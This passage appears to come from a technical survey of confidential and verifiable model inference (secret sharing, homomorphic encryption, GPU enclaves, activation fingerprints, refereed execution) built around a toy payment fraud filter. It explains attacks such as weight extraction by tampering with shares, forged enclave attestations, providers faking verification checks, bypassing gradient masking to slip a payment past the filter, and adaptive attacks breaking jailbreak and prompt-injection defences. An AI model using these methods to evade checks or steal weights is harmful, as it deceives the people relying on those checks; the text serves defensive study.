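The shares add up to 105, or 8 modulo 97, which is 2 × 4.

The announced 79 reveals nothing about the weight, because any other weight would also have given 79 with some other a. But each triple can safely be used for only one multiplication, because if the provider used the same a for two weights, subtracting one announced number from the other would give the difference between the weights.

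The two sides can compute all the filter's products in one exchange. Each side then adds up its shares of the products to get a share of the score, which is 3. The triples must be made beforehand, either by a helper who colludes with neither side or by the two sides together using homomorphic encryption.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the provider does the whole computation alone on numbers it can't read. In a toy version, the merchant chooses a secret key, K = 1,000,003, and encrypts a number m as m + 97r + Kq, with new random numbers r and q each time. To decrypt, it divides by K and takes the remainder, then divides that remainder by 97 and takes the remainder again.

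| Input | r | q | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 4 | 5 | 12 | 12,000,525 |
| x₂ = 3 | 8 | 31 | 31,000,872 |
| x₃ = 2 | 3 | 27 | 27,000,374 |

The provider applies the filter to the ciphertexts as if they were ordinary inputs:

2 · 12,000,525 + 31,000,872 + 2 · 27,000,374 − 12 = 109,002,658

The merchant divides by K, which leaves 2,331, and then by 97, which leaves 3, the correct score.

This toy is far too small to be secure, but it shares two problems with real schemes. First, the multiples of 97 are noise, and the noise grows. The product of the first two ciphertexts leaves a remainder of 489 · 779 = 380,931 when divided by K, which still decrypts correctly to 12. Multiplying by the third ciphertext pushes the noise far above K, and decryption fails. Real schemes also allow only a limited number of multiplications before the provider must refresh the ciphertext by *bootstrapping*,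 which in effect runs the decryption under encryption and takes a lot of computation.

The second problem is that the noise can reveal the weights. The merchant knows the noise it put in, so from 2,331 it learns that 489w₁ + 779w₂ + 293w₃ + w₄ = 2,331, which reveals much more about the weights than the score does. To hide them, the provider has to add a large amount of its own random noise before replying. Some systems don't try to hide the weights. For example, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that runs Llama 3 on encrypted prompts, to protect only the prompt, and they treat the weights as public.

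Most homomorphic systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which calculates with approximate numbers. It packs many numbers into each ciphertext, so one operation acts on all of them at once. *Cachemir* (2026) packs 32,768 into each.

### Why the decision costs more than the score

In ordinary inference, matrix products take most of the computing time. Das and colleagues point out that in encrypted computation the other steps, such as turning the score into "block" or "approve", take most of the time instead. A linear layer needs one exchange of messages with secret sharing, and uses few of the allowed multiplications with homomorphic encryption.

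With secret sharing, neither side can tell from its share whether the score is negative, so they need a separate protocol to test this. The classic protocol is a *garbled circuit*. One side writes the comparison as a network of logic gates and encrypts each gate's table so that the other side can read only one entry. Even a simple comparison takes many gates, and a neural network needs a comparison for each of its many intermediate values. A newer method, *function secret sharing*, splits the function itself into two keys. Each side applies its key to a masked value, and the two results add up to the answer. This needs much less communication during inference, but someone has to produce and deliver very large keys beforehand.

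Homomorphic encryption has no direct way to compare numbers, or to compute the exponentials and divisions inside a language model. Developers replace these operations with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. Fan and colleagues bound the polynomial degree sufficient for a given error, and the bound grows in proportion to the range of inputs the polynomial must cover. Language models produce a few very large intermediate values, which widen that range for all the others. Fan and colleagues therefore rotate the model's internal coordinates to spread these values out, and put a fixed, public piece of text before each prompt to absorb others. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* applies the same idea to secret sharing and speeds up softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions, more than fivefold.

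The user therefore often gets an answer from an altered model, much as zero-knowledge proofs use an integer version of the model. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, only 7 run the original model exactly, while 40 approximate it and 14 change its structure.

### From CryptoNets to Llama

CryptoNets (2016) ran a small classifier of handwritten digits on encrypted images, replacing the usual non-linear functions with squaring. It avoided bootstrapping, and without bootstrapping this approach only works for networks with few layers. Gazelle (2018) combined homomorphic encryption for the linear layers with garbled circuits for the rest, using secret shares to carry values between them. Delphi (2020) moved the homomorphic encryption into a preprocessing phase that the two sides can finish before the user has an input, so the linear layers need only fast arithmetic in the online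 phase.

Recent systems run language models. Das and colleagues collected the figures for the first four systems in the table. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for Sylph and for its own system. *Cerium* (2025) and Fan and colleagues each report their own. The last four rows give the time to process a 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.

| System | Method | Parameters | Time | Communication |
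|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Sharing among three parties | 7 billion | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token |
| SIGMA (2024) | Function secret sharing with a dealer | 7–13 billion | 23–38 s per pass, online phase only | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Both techniques, two parties | 7 billion | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token |
| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 52 s per token in batches of 32, about 28 min singly | Input and output only |
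| Cerium (2025) | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 241 s on one GPU, 43 s on eight | Input and output only |
| Sylph (2026) | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 116 s on one GPU, 20 s on eight | Input and output only |
| Themis (2026), by Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 366 s on one GPU | Input and output only |
| TurboFHE (2026) | Homomorphic | 8 billion | 94.5 s on one GPU, 25.3 s on eight | Input and output only |

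The systems in the table can't be ranked, because they differ in hardware, in what they protect and in what their reported measurements include. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems and found only one that met all their conditions for a direct comparison. Even in that pair, only one paper includes the user's own preparation in the running time.

*Cerium* gives a time of 0.02 seconds for the same prompt without encryption, so encryption made the run about 12,000 times slower on one GPU. TurboFHE's fastest single-GPU time, 85 seconds on different hardware, is still more than 4,000 times *Cerium*'s unencrypted time. Both ratios are far above the overhead of FlashProve's proofs.

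The homomorphic times also cover only reading the prompt, and the model must do another pass for each further token of its reply. *Cachemir* reduces that work by storing intermediate results from earlier tokens, as ordinary inference usually does, but in encrypted form.

Running larger models under full protection is still impractical. By Das and colleagues' count, the largest dense model run this way has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take from about two minutes to several hours per token, and that SIGMA's method would need about 1.4 terabytes of keys. These projections extrapolate to a model more than five times the size of the largest one measured, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

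Encrypted computation is much more realistic for a fraud filter, because the filter can be far smaller. TurboFHE runs BERT-Base, a text model with 110 million parameters, in 15 seconds on one GPU and 4.9 seconds on eight. A filter with four weights would need a few multiplications and one comparison.

### When the user cheats

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of dishonest party. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A *malicious* party may do anything. Protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties are much faster, and 55 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed use them. Only four are secure against malicious parties.

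*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this can matter. In protocols like Gazelle and Delphi, the user holds a share of every intermediate value in the network. Suppose one such value is −5, which is 92 modulo 97, split into 60 for the provider and 32 for the user. The next step is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, so an honest run replaces the −5 with 0.

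A cheating user adds 40 to its share, making it 72. The shares now add up to 35 modulo 97, so ReLU returns 35 in new shares. The user subtracts 40 from its new share, and the next layer receives −5. The provider can't detect this, because 72 looks as random as 32. By doing this at every ReLU, the user turns the whole network into a system of linear equations that it can solve for the weights.

The attack in *Muse* recovers the weights exactly and needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack of the time, so a protocol meant to protect the weights can leave them less safe than an ordinary service that only returns answers. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) estimates that the black-box attack takes about 200 queries per weight. It puts the total for the *Muse* attack at the number of weights divided by the number of classes, since each query returns a score for every class. At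 that rate, an attacker could recover all the weights of a classifier with ten classes and a million weights in about 100,000 queries. An attacker who recovered a fraud filter's weights this way could then compute gradients as in any white-box attack.

Returning only the class label, without scores, makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. Chen and Fan recover weights from labels alone, with an average error below 0.03%, in just under 50 queries per weight. Recovering the roughly 11.7 million weights of ResNet-18, the image classifier they tested, therefore takes more than 500 million queries. Each query is a full run of the protocol, so the label-only attack is practical only against small models. Neither attack applies to systems that use only homomorphic encryption, because the user never holds a share of an intermediate value.

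The usual protection is to authenticate the shares. The provider chooses a secret number k, say 11, and for each value y the two sides also hold shares of a tag, k·y. A user who raises y by 40 must also raise the tag by 40·11. Without knowing k, the user has a 1 in 97 chance of guessing that amount, and real systems use much larger fields to make the chance far smaller.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues built this into a protocol, also called Muse, whose online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than the semi-honest equivalent and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the overhead is in the preprocessing, where they acknowledge a 20-fold increase in communication. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) puts Muse's computation and communication at at least 15 times Delphi's.

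Fang, Zheng and Gu report in *CRISP* (2026) that the *SIMC* protocol (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) cut Muse's communication by a factor of more than 28, and that CRISP cuts it by up to a further 94%. They also found that SIMC could leak intermediate values if developers combined it with certain later optimisations of garbled circuits, such as reusing a circuit for several inputs.

All of these protocols still assume that the *provider* is semi-honest. Lehmkuhl and colleagues argue that there is only one provider, whereas clients are numerous and anonymous and have varied motives. Fang and colleagues add that the provider has a reputation to lose. The assumption may be reasonable when the aim is to protect the provider's weights, but a merchant who suspects the provider of running a cheaper model can't rely on it.

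### When the provider cheats

Hiding the input does not prove that the provider ran the promised model. In the toy scheme, the provider could ignore the payment and return the plain number 96. The merchant would decrypt it to 96, which stands for −1, and approve the payment. Real schemes usually have a public encryption key, so a provider can encrypt a made-up answer there too. It can also run a worse model on the encrypted input. Dong, Weng and colleagues say in *Fusion* that earlier protocols against malicious servers had ignored this risk.

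One remedy is to authenticate both sides' shares with a key k that neither side knows, so that neither can change a value unnoticed. But the tags only show that the computation was correct for whatever weights the provider put in, so the provider must also prove that those weights match its published commitment.

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) protects transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 against malicious parties, with online speeds comparable to those of semi-honest systems. It uses three computing parties, and such protocols generally assume that at most one cheats. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds up to 18.9 times those of earlier malicious-secure frameworks, with communication that grows only in proportion to the number of parties.

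Verifiable homomorphic encryption needs no additional parties. The provider returns the encrypted answer with a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the committed model to the ciphertext it received. This relies only on the security of the encryption and the proof system. However, the provider has to prove the encrypted computation, including every bootstrapping step, so the two overheads multiply. If proving a computation took 70 times as long as running it, and encryption made inference 4,000 times slower, proving the encrypted inference would take 280,000 times as long as plain inference, which is prohibitive for language models.

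In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) use the privacy of the prompt to create a check that takes much less computation. In their first protocol, the user hides a few extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the encrypted prompt. The user also sets the model's attention so that the sentinels and the real prompt don't affect each other. The model returns a list of scores for the next token at every position, and the user compares the scores at the sentinels with the correct ones from a public list. Because the provider can't see which tokens are sentinels, it has to process everything properly to be sure of passing.

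The scores can distinguish a model from slightly altered versions of itself. Pal and colleagues measured the total difference between the scores from two runs of three sentinels. When both runs used the same model, rounding caused a difference of up to 10.9. The difference was at least 471 when one run used a copy trained for one more step on a single example, and at least 3,499 when one used a copy with its weights stored in 8 bits. A threshold of 15 to 20 therefore separates honest runs from all the substitutions they tried.

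The check is weak against a provider that runs the right model on only some of the tokens. With 100 real tokens and three sentinels, a provider that skips one token at random passes 97% of the time, though it saves almost no computation. If it skips half the tokens, it still passes about 12% of the time. Checks over many queries would quickly catch this, but a merchant who cares about one particular payment has little protection.

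The second protocol is meant to close this gap. The user also mixes one of 100 secret noise patterns into the real tokens, and a small trained program checks for that pattern in the model's output at every position. A provider that skips a token should have at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern.

But the program recognises the right pattern only about 99% of the time, and the user accepts only if it is right on every token. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would pass with a 128-token prompt only about 28% of the time. The errors are probably correlated, because Pal and colleagues got their best results with the same noise on every token. Using the same noise may also let a provider skip a token and copy the output from a neighbouring position, which carries the same pattern.

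With SIGMA as the privacy method, the second protocol takes 22 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 370 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same hardware. The comparison favors the newer method because SIGMA's time appears to exclude generating its huge keys, and zkLLM dates from 2024, well before FlashProve.

The protocols also assume more than a zero-knowledge proof does. A trusted party must build the list of correct scores and train the program that recognises the noise. With secret sharing, the computing parties must not all collude. Most importantly for secret models, Pal and colleagues assume that the weights are public. A provider with a secret model could let an auditor prepare the list, but publishing it would reveal the model's exact scores on thousands of inputs, and an attacker might learn something about the weights from them.

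## The case for cheaper checks: trusted hardware, fingerprints and repeated execution

Full proofs and encrypted computation give strong guarantees, but both take many times as much computing as running the model. Supporters of checks that take less computing think most customers don't need that much certainty, because they worry mainly about coarse faults, such as a provider that serves a smaller model, stores the weights with fewer digits or has a bug. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two real examples. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested other companies that serve its open model Kimi K2, some matched its reference behaviour only 61–72% of the time on one coarse measure. Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its own service had stopped the model from picking the most likely words and had gone unnoticed for weeks.

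A fault like that affects many answers, so a checker can find it by testing a few. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) add an economic argument in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*: even if each check often misses cheating, a provider that cheats routinely will soon fail one, and a large enough penalty makes cheating unprofitable. As with the sentinel tokens, this is little help to a merchant who cares about one payment.

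### Enclaves and the chain of attestation

An enclave is a hardware-sealed region of a processor that can report which code it runs. On servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP seal off a whole virtual machine from the computer's operator. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Suppose the payment filter runs in such an enclave. The merchant encrypts the payment with a key that only the enclave can use, and the provider delivers the weights in the same way. The CPU encrypts whatever the enclave writes to main memory, using a key that the computer's operator never gets. The CPU and the GPU agree on further keys to encrypt the data that passes between them. The payment and the weights therefore stay encrypted outside the chips.

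The GPU's own memory is an exception, at least on the H100, where the data in it is not encrypted. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, and a hardware firewall keeps outsiders from reading it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts this memory, but *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as readable there too, because decrypting them on every pass would take too long.

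The merchant also needs evidence that the enclave is real. This is the job of attestation, a statement signed by hardware about the code and data loaded into an enclave. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how NVIDIA's version works from patents, open driver code and their own experiments on an H100:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture.
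2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then derives an attestation key from the burned-in secret and hashes of the firmware, so different firmware would lead to a different key.
3. The GPU signs a report with that key. The report has room for 64 hashes of firmware and settings.
4. A program in the CPU's enclave follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root key. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values.

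The CPU signs a similar statement about the software in its enclave, which leads back to a key held by Intel or AMD.

None of these standard measurements covers the weights. To include them, the developer can write the enclave's program so that it hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result in the CPU's signed statement. For the payment filter, the program would read (2, 1, 2, −12) and the random number r, compute the commitment, and start only if the result matched the published one. The merchant then checks that the code hash belongs to a program that does this. Somebody independent has to read that program, because one that secretly copied every payment to the provider would get an equally valid attestation.

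If all this works, the enclave delivers correct execution, secret weights and secret input together, which neither a proof nor encrypted computation does alone. It also runs the real floating-point model, so nobody has to build an integer version. (Some developers put only part of a model in an enclave, which protects less.)

Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks. With the protection on, 99.78% of the GPU's control registers returned zero to an outside reader, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. Commands between the CPU and GPU were encrypted, but most of the bookkeeping data sent with them was readable, and an attacker could alter some of it to repeat or drop commands. The researchers couldn't assess the path that carries most ordinary GPU work, because its software is closed-source. Customers therefore have to trust NVIDIA's design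 as well as its signing key.

### How much slower enclaves are

Recent measurements range from almost no slowdown to a loss of more than half the normal speed, depending on the software and workload. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on one H100. With the protection on, tokens per second fell by about 15% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for the 30-billion-parameter one. The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive.

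The performance loss can be smaller on Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1.5% for a 229-billion-parameter model on four B200 GPUs, and about 3% on eight. With unadapted standard software, losses were 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains the wide range. On a B300, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed with the protection on. The delay comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, because each transfer has a fixed setup time and transfers that normally overlap have to wait for each other. In the main comparison, throughput fell by between 1% and 28%. Two other models slowed down more, DeepSeek V4 Flash by a factor of up to 1.7 and GLM-4.7-Flash by a factor of up to 2.4. For one model, changing a single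 setting so that the software stopped trying to overlap transfers recovered 57% of the loss.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which runs a confidential-AI cloud, so both teams have a commercial reason to want low overhead figures. But even the highest overheads they report are far below that of a proof.

Yin and Wang also report a gap in attestation that affects large models. A model that needs several GPUs sends data through switches between them, and on the B300 the computer's operator controls the software that sets up those switches. The customer can verify each GPU but not that software or the routes it sets.

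### When the machine's owner is the attacker

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. It disproved the assumption that encrypted memory is secure against someone who has the machine, or at least that breaking it would take an expensive laboratory. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

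The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, in some cases including the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. Anyone with an attestation key can sign false statements. According to the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. They could also run AI workloads unprotected while appearing to use NVIDIA's protection, because the GPU's evidence depends on the CPU enclave being genuine.

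Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that neither plans a mitigation, and according to the essay, Intel can't repair its memory encryption with an update. Gu and colleagues also list a series of software flaws in both companies' enclaves, published up to 2026, but firmware and microcode updates can address these.

How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. Makers designed enclaves largely for customers who rent computers from a cloud company, and a large cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers. A merchant checking a provider that runs its own servers in its own data centre is in a worse position, because the provider has all the physical access it needs to attack them. The provider could improve the evidence by renting machines from a company it doesn't control, since cheating would then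 require the two to collude. But it would then rely on the same enclaves to keep its weights secret from that company.

Stolen keys also weaken old evidence. A zero-knowledge proof would still convince a court years later. But unless a third party recorded an attestation when it was made, an opponent could argue that someone later extracted the key and used it to sign a backdated statement.

### Fingerprints of a computation

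The remaining cheap methods need no special hardware. In all of them, someone repeats at least part of the computation and compares the results.

An auditor with the weights can easily check the payment filter by recomputing its score. Language models are harder to check because rounding differs between machines and between runs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on the same software gave 80 different outputs, even with random word selection turned off. A checker therefore has to distinguish harmless rounding differences from cheating.

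Repeating the work is at least faster than doing it the first time. A model generates its answer one token at a time, but a checker who has the finished answer can process all the tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this raises throughput three to five times, while *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts the checker's work at about 1% of the original. The estimates may differ because a busy server already handles many users' requests together, which makes the original run more efficient.

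TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer and their positions, because rounding disturbs the largest values least. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The checker runs the model on the same text and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size.

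Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 of the 128, so the developers set the limit at 38. When the provider used a different model, at least 125 differed. When it secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 did. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no misses in their tests.

The TOPLOC paper also describes what its method can miss. Small changes to the prompt or slight further training are harder to detect, so a few training steps that added a backdoor might get through. A provider could also write the answer with a small model and then run the large one over the finished text, which takes much less time than generating the text with the large model. The fingerprint would still be valid, because it shows only that the large model processed the text, not that it chose the words.

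### Repeating a run with the same seed

Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of words. Many language models choose each token by adding random noise to the score of every candidate and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they get the same noise. Suppose a model is writing a recommendation about a payment:

| Candidate | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
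|---|---|---|---|
| block | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| approve | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| review | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

An honest provider returns "approve". If a provider returned another token instead, the checker would record a difference of 0.1 for "block", which rounding might explain, or 2.3 for "review", which rounding could hardly explain. The checker averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

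In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the proper 16-bit version within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Subtler savings, such as storing the results from earlier tokens in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the standard score could not reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting when honest providers used different GPUs.

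A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. Both sides use a shared random seed to combine thousands of activations into a few numbers. A toy version for the payment filter would take the four products 8, 3, 4 and −12, flip some signs at random, and send the sum, 8 − 3 + 4 − 12 = −3. A provider that had replaced the third weight with 1 would get −5. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't show how the provider chose the tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods when the stakes are high.

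### Who can do the checking

The merchant doesn't know the weights, so it can't tell whether −3 is the right fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues state that outsiders can't use their methods to verify a closed model. The checker also needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the provider, and the seed if it uses Token-DiFR.

Some statistical tests don't need the weights, but they are less sensitive. They compare a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, and for a closed model only the provider or an auditor could supply the trusted answers. Another simple statistical check measures how likely the service's answers are under the proper model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could defeat this check by adjusting how randomly its cheaper model picked words.

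So these methods suit a trusted auditor. The auditor could receive the weights under a confidentiality agreement, check them against the published commitment, and then repeat a random sample of the provider's answers. If the provider used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and repeating any of those requests reliably exposed the switch, a sample of 500 would miss the fraud only 0.7% of the time. The same sample size would work whether the provider had served a thousand answers or a billion. But the auditor would see users' inputs, and the auditor's copy of the weights could be stolen.

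Paid auditors may also be lazy and approve everything without checking, since nearly all answers are honest. VeriLLM, a scheme for networks of many small providers, makes each auditor commit to its own intermediate values and then reveal randomly chosen ones. It works as long as one auditor is honest, but every auditor has to hold the part of the model it checks.

### Letting a referee settle disputes

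Verde (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) works with a checker that has far less computing power. The client gives the same task to two or more providers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they don't, the checker finds the first step where the providers disagree and recomputes only that step.

Suppose two providers run the payment filter and report these running totals:

| After term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
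|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 8 | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| Provider B | 8 | 11 | 11 | −1 |

They first disagree at the third term. The referee computes 11 + 2 × 2 = 15 and rules for A. In a large model, the providers send hashes of their intermediate results, and the referee recomputes one operation, such as part of a matrix product. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

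This works only if honest providers get identical results, down to the last bit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU, which made a Llama model with about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower. They estimated that having at least two providers do the work takes two to ten times the original computation in total. The proofs they compared this with took at least 10,000 times the original computation, but FlashProve has since narrowed the gap considerably.

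The guarantee holds if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers are dishonest, the referee still picks a winner, and the client accepts a wrong answer. This is a serious problem for a secret model, which normally has only one provider. A second company would need a copy of the weights, and a second data centre owned by the same company would not be independent. The referee in the example also had to learn the third weight, so each dispute reveals part of the model to the referee.

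### Proving only part of the computation

Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that falls between a full proof and a repeat run. The provider commits to the weights beforehand, and to every activation after each run. The customer then picks a random output of the network, and the provider reveals the activations and weights that feed into it, with evidence that they match the commitments. The customer recomputes that output, picks one of the revealed activations at random, and repeats the check on it, working back through the layers to the input the customer supplied.

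Checking isolated values would take less work, but the researchers found that the differences between models mostly appear in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass even if the provider had run a different model. Checking a path from the output back to the input makes the provider connect its answer to the customer's data.

Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for the older full proofs that Anchuri and colleagues used as a benchmark. In tests with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the method caught providers that had used a substantially different model. The researchers also tried and failed to forge activations that would pass, but this evidence is experimental, and a cleverer forgery might succeed. For language models, they leave open how to catch a provider that tampers with an answer in arbitrary ways,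 since a small change may affect few of the possible paths.

The customer needs only the commitment to start, a clear advantage over fingerprints. However, the provider reveals the sampled weights in readable form. A single check of the payment filter would reveal all four of its weights. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, checking each value on the path reveals 4,096 weights, so enough queries would expose much of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero knowledge and expect this to remain much faster than existing full proofs. Song's FlashProve-Next already combines random sampling with hidden weights, though its proofs take far longer than milliseconds.

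### How the methods compare

The table includes full proofs and homomorphic encryption for comparison. The costs are relative to an ordinary run of the same model.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Who needs the weights | What is hidden from whom | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Nobody, if the cryptography holds | Provider | Weights from the user | 70–95 times for the proof |
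| Homomorphic encryption | Provider, for a correct answer | Provider | Input from the provider; in some systems, weights from the user | Thousands of times |
| Enclave | Chip makers and whoever has physical access | Provider, which loads them into the enclave | Input from the provider; weights from the user and the machine's operator | Mostly 1–40% slower; a factor of 2.4 in the worst test |
| Fingerprint or same-seed run (TOPLOC, DiFR) | Auditor | Provider and auditor | Weights from the public; nothing from the auditor | Up to one extra run per answer checked |
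| Refereed execution (Verde) | At least one provider, and the referee | All providers and the referee | Little from any of them | 2–10 times |
| Sampled paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Nobody, for catching a very different model | Provider; the user sees a sample | Only the unsampled weights from the user | Milliseconds for the evidence |

Of these methods, only the enclave gives the public evidence about a closed model without revealing any weights to a checker. A provider could strengthen that evidence by also letting an auditor recompute a random sample of the answers. A stolen attestation key wouldn't help the provider pass this audit, because a cheaper model's answers would still differ from the auditor's. But the provider would have to keep the sampled inputs for the auditor, which would give up some of the privacy the enclave was meant to provide.

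## The case for publishing the weights

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. Only the key should have to stay secret, and users should be able to change it at will. Modern cryptographers follow this principle when they publish their ciphers and let strangers try to break them. Supporters of open weights apply it to AI models. They argue that a model that is safe only while its weights are secret isn't really safe, and that secrecy also keeps out people who would find its faults.

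### Whether weights can serve as a key

Weights make a poor key, though a provider could argue that they serve as one, with the architecture as the cipher. Kerckhoffs wanted a key that people could remember without notes, and common modern ciphers use keys of 16 bytes. The 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the provider has to load them onto every group of machines that serves the model. Their size makes them slower to steal, but the many copies give a thief more places to steal them from.

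Stolen weights are also harder to replace than a stolen cipher key. A new key takes a moment to generate, and the old one is then useless against new messages. A provider whose weights are stolen has to train a new model, and if it uses the same data, the new model will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses, because adversarial inputs often work on more than one model.

Every answer a model gives reveals something about its weights, whereas even a billion messages encrypted with a good cipher reveal almost nothing about the key. If the payment filter showed its raw scores, someone could solve for all four of its weights by submitting four suitable payments. A large model that returns only a decision also leaks information about its weights, but much more slowly.

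The weights fail as a key, but that doesn't mean providers should publish them. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that somebody can build a system that stays secure when its workings are public. Cryptographers have such ciphers, but nobody has yet built a large image classifier or language model that reliably withstands a determined attacker who has its weights. When a published cipher turns out to be weak, people can switch to a better one, but publishing a model whose weaknesses nobody can repair may mostly help attackers. The principle is therefore a good reason not to rely on secret weights, but a much weaker reason to give up whatever protection secrecy adds.

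### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers have previously mistaken making adversarial inputs harder to find for removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that their designers claimed would hold even against attackers who had the weights. Seven of the defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which left the adversarial inputs in place. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other one partly.

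Suppose the provider of the payment filter rounds each amount to the nearest €100 before scoring it. Changing the amount by a few euros then usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient for the amount is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck. The thief can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then 2 again, so the thief can see that lowering the amount lowers the score. A payment of €240 rounds to €200 and scores 4 + 3 + 4 − 12 = −1, so it goes through. The limit is just under €250, the same as without the rounding.

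Other defences changed the input at random, for example by resizing an image by a different amount each time. Those random choices were the closest thing in these defences to a short key that the defender can change at will. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and found alterations that worked for most draws. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for several of the nine defences. The best defence trained the model on adversarial inputs, which changed what the model computed, and under attack the model still classified 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly.

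The experiments show that a failed gradient attack is poor evidence of safety, though they don't prove that hiding weights fails, because the attackers had the weights. One warning sign the researchers list is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, which should never happen because anyone with the weights can run the black-box attack too.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later found much the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They adapted their attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in text that a model reads. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Several of the attack methods needed no gradients, so secret weights would not have stopped them.

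### What auditors can do with the weights

An auditor who can only send inputs to a model has to guess which ones will expose a fault. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access. With the weights, an auditor can run gradient attacks, study the activations, and train the model a little further to reveal behavior that its safeguards suppress. They also want auditors to see the training data, the code and the developer's test results.

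The backdoor at €313.13 is a good example. An auditor with query access would find it only by trying that exact amount, whereas in a small filter the weights would probably give it away. (In some kinds of network, cryptographers can plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly find even with the weights.)

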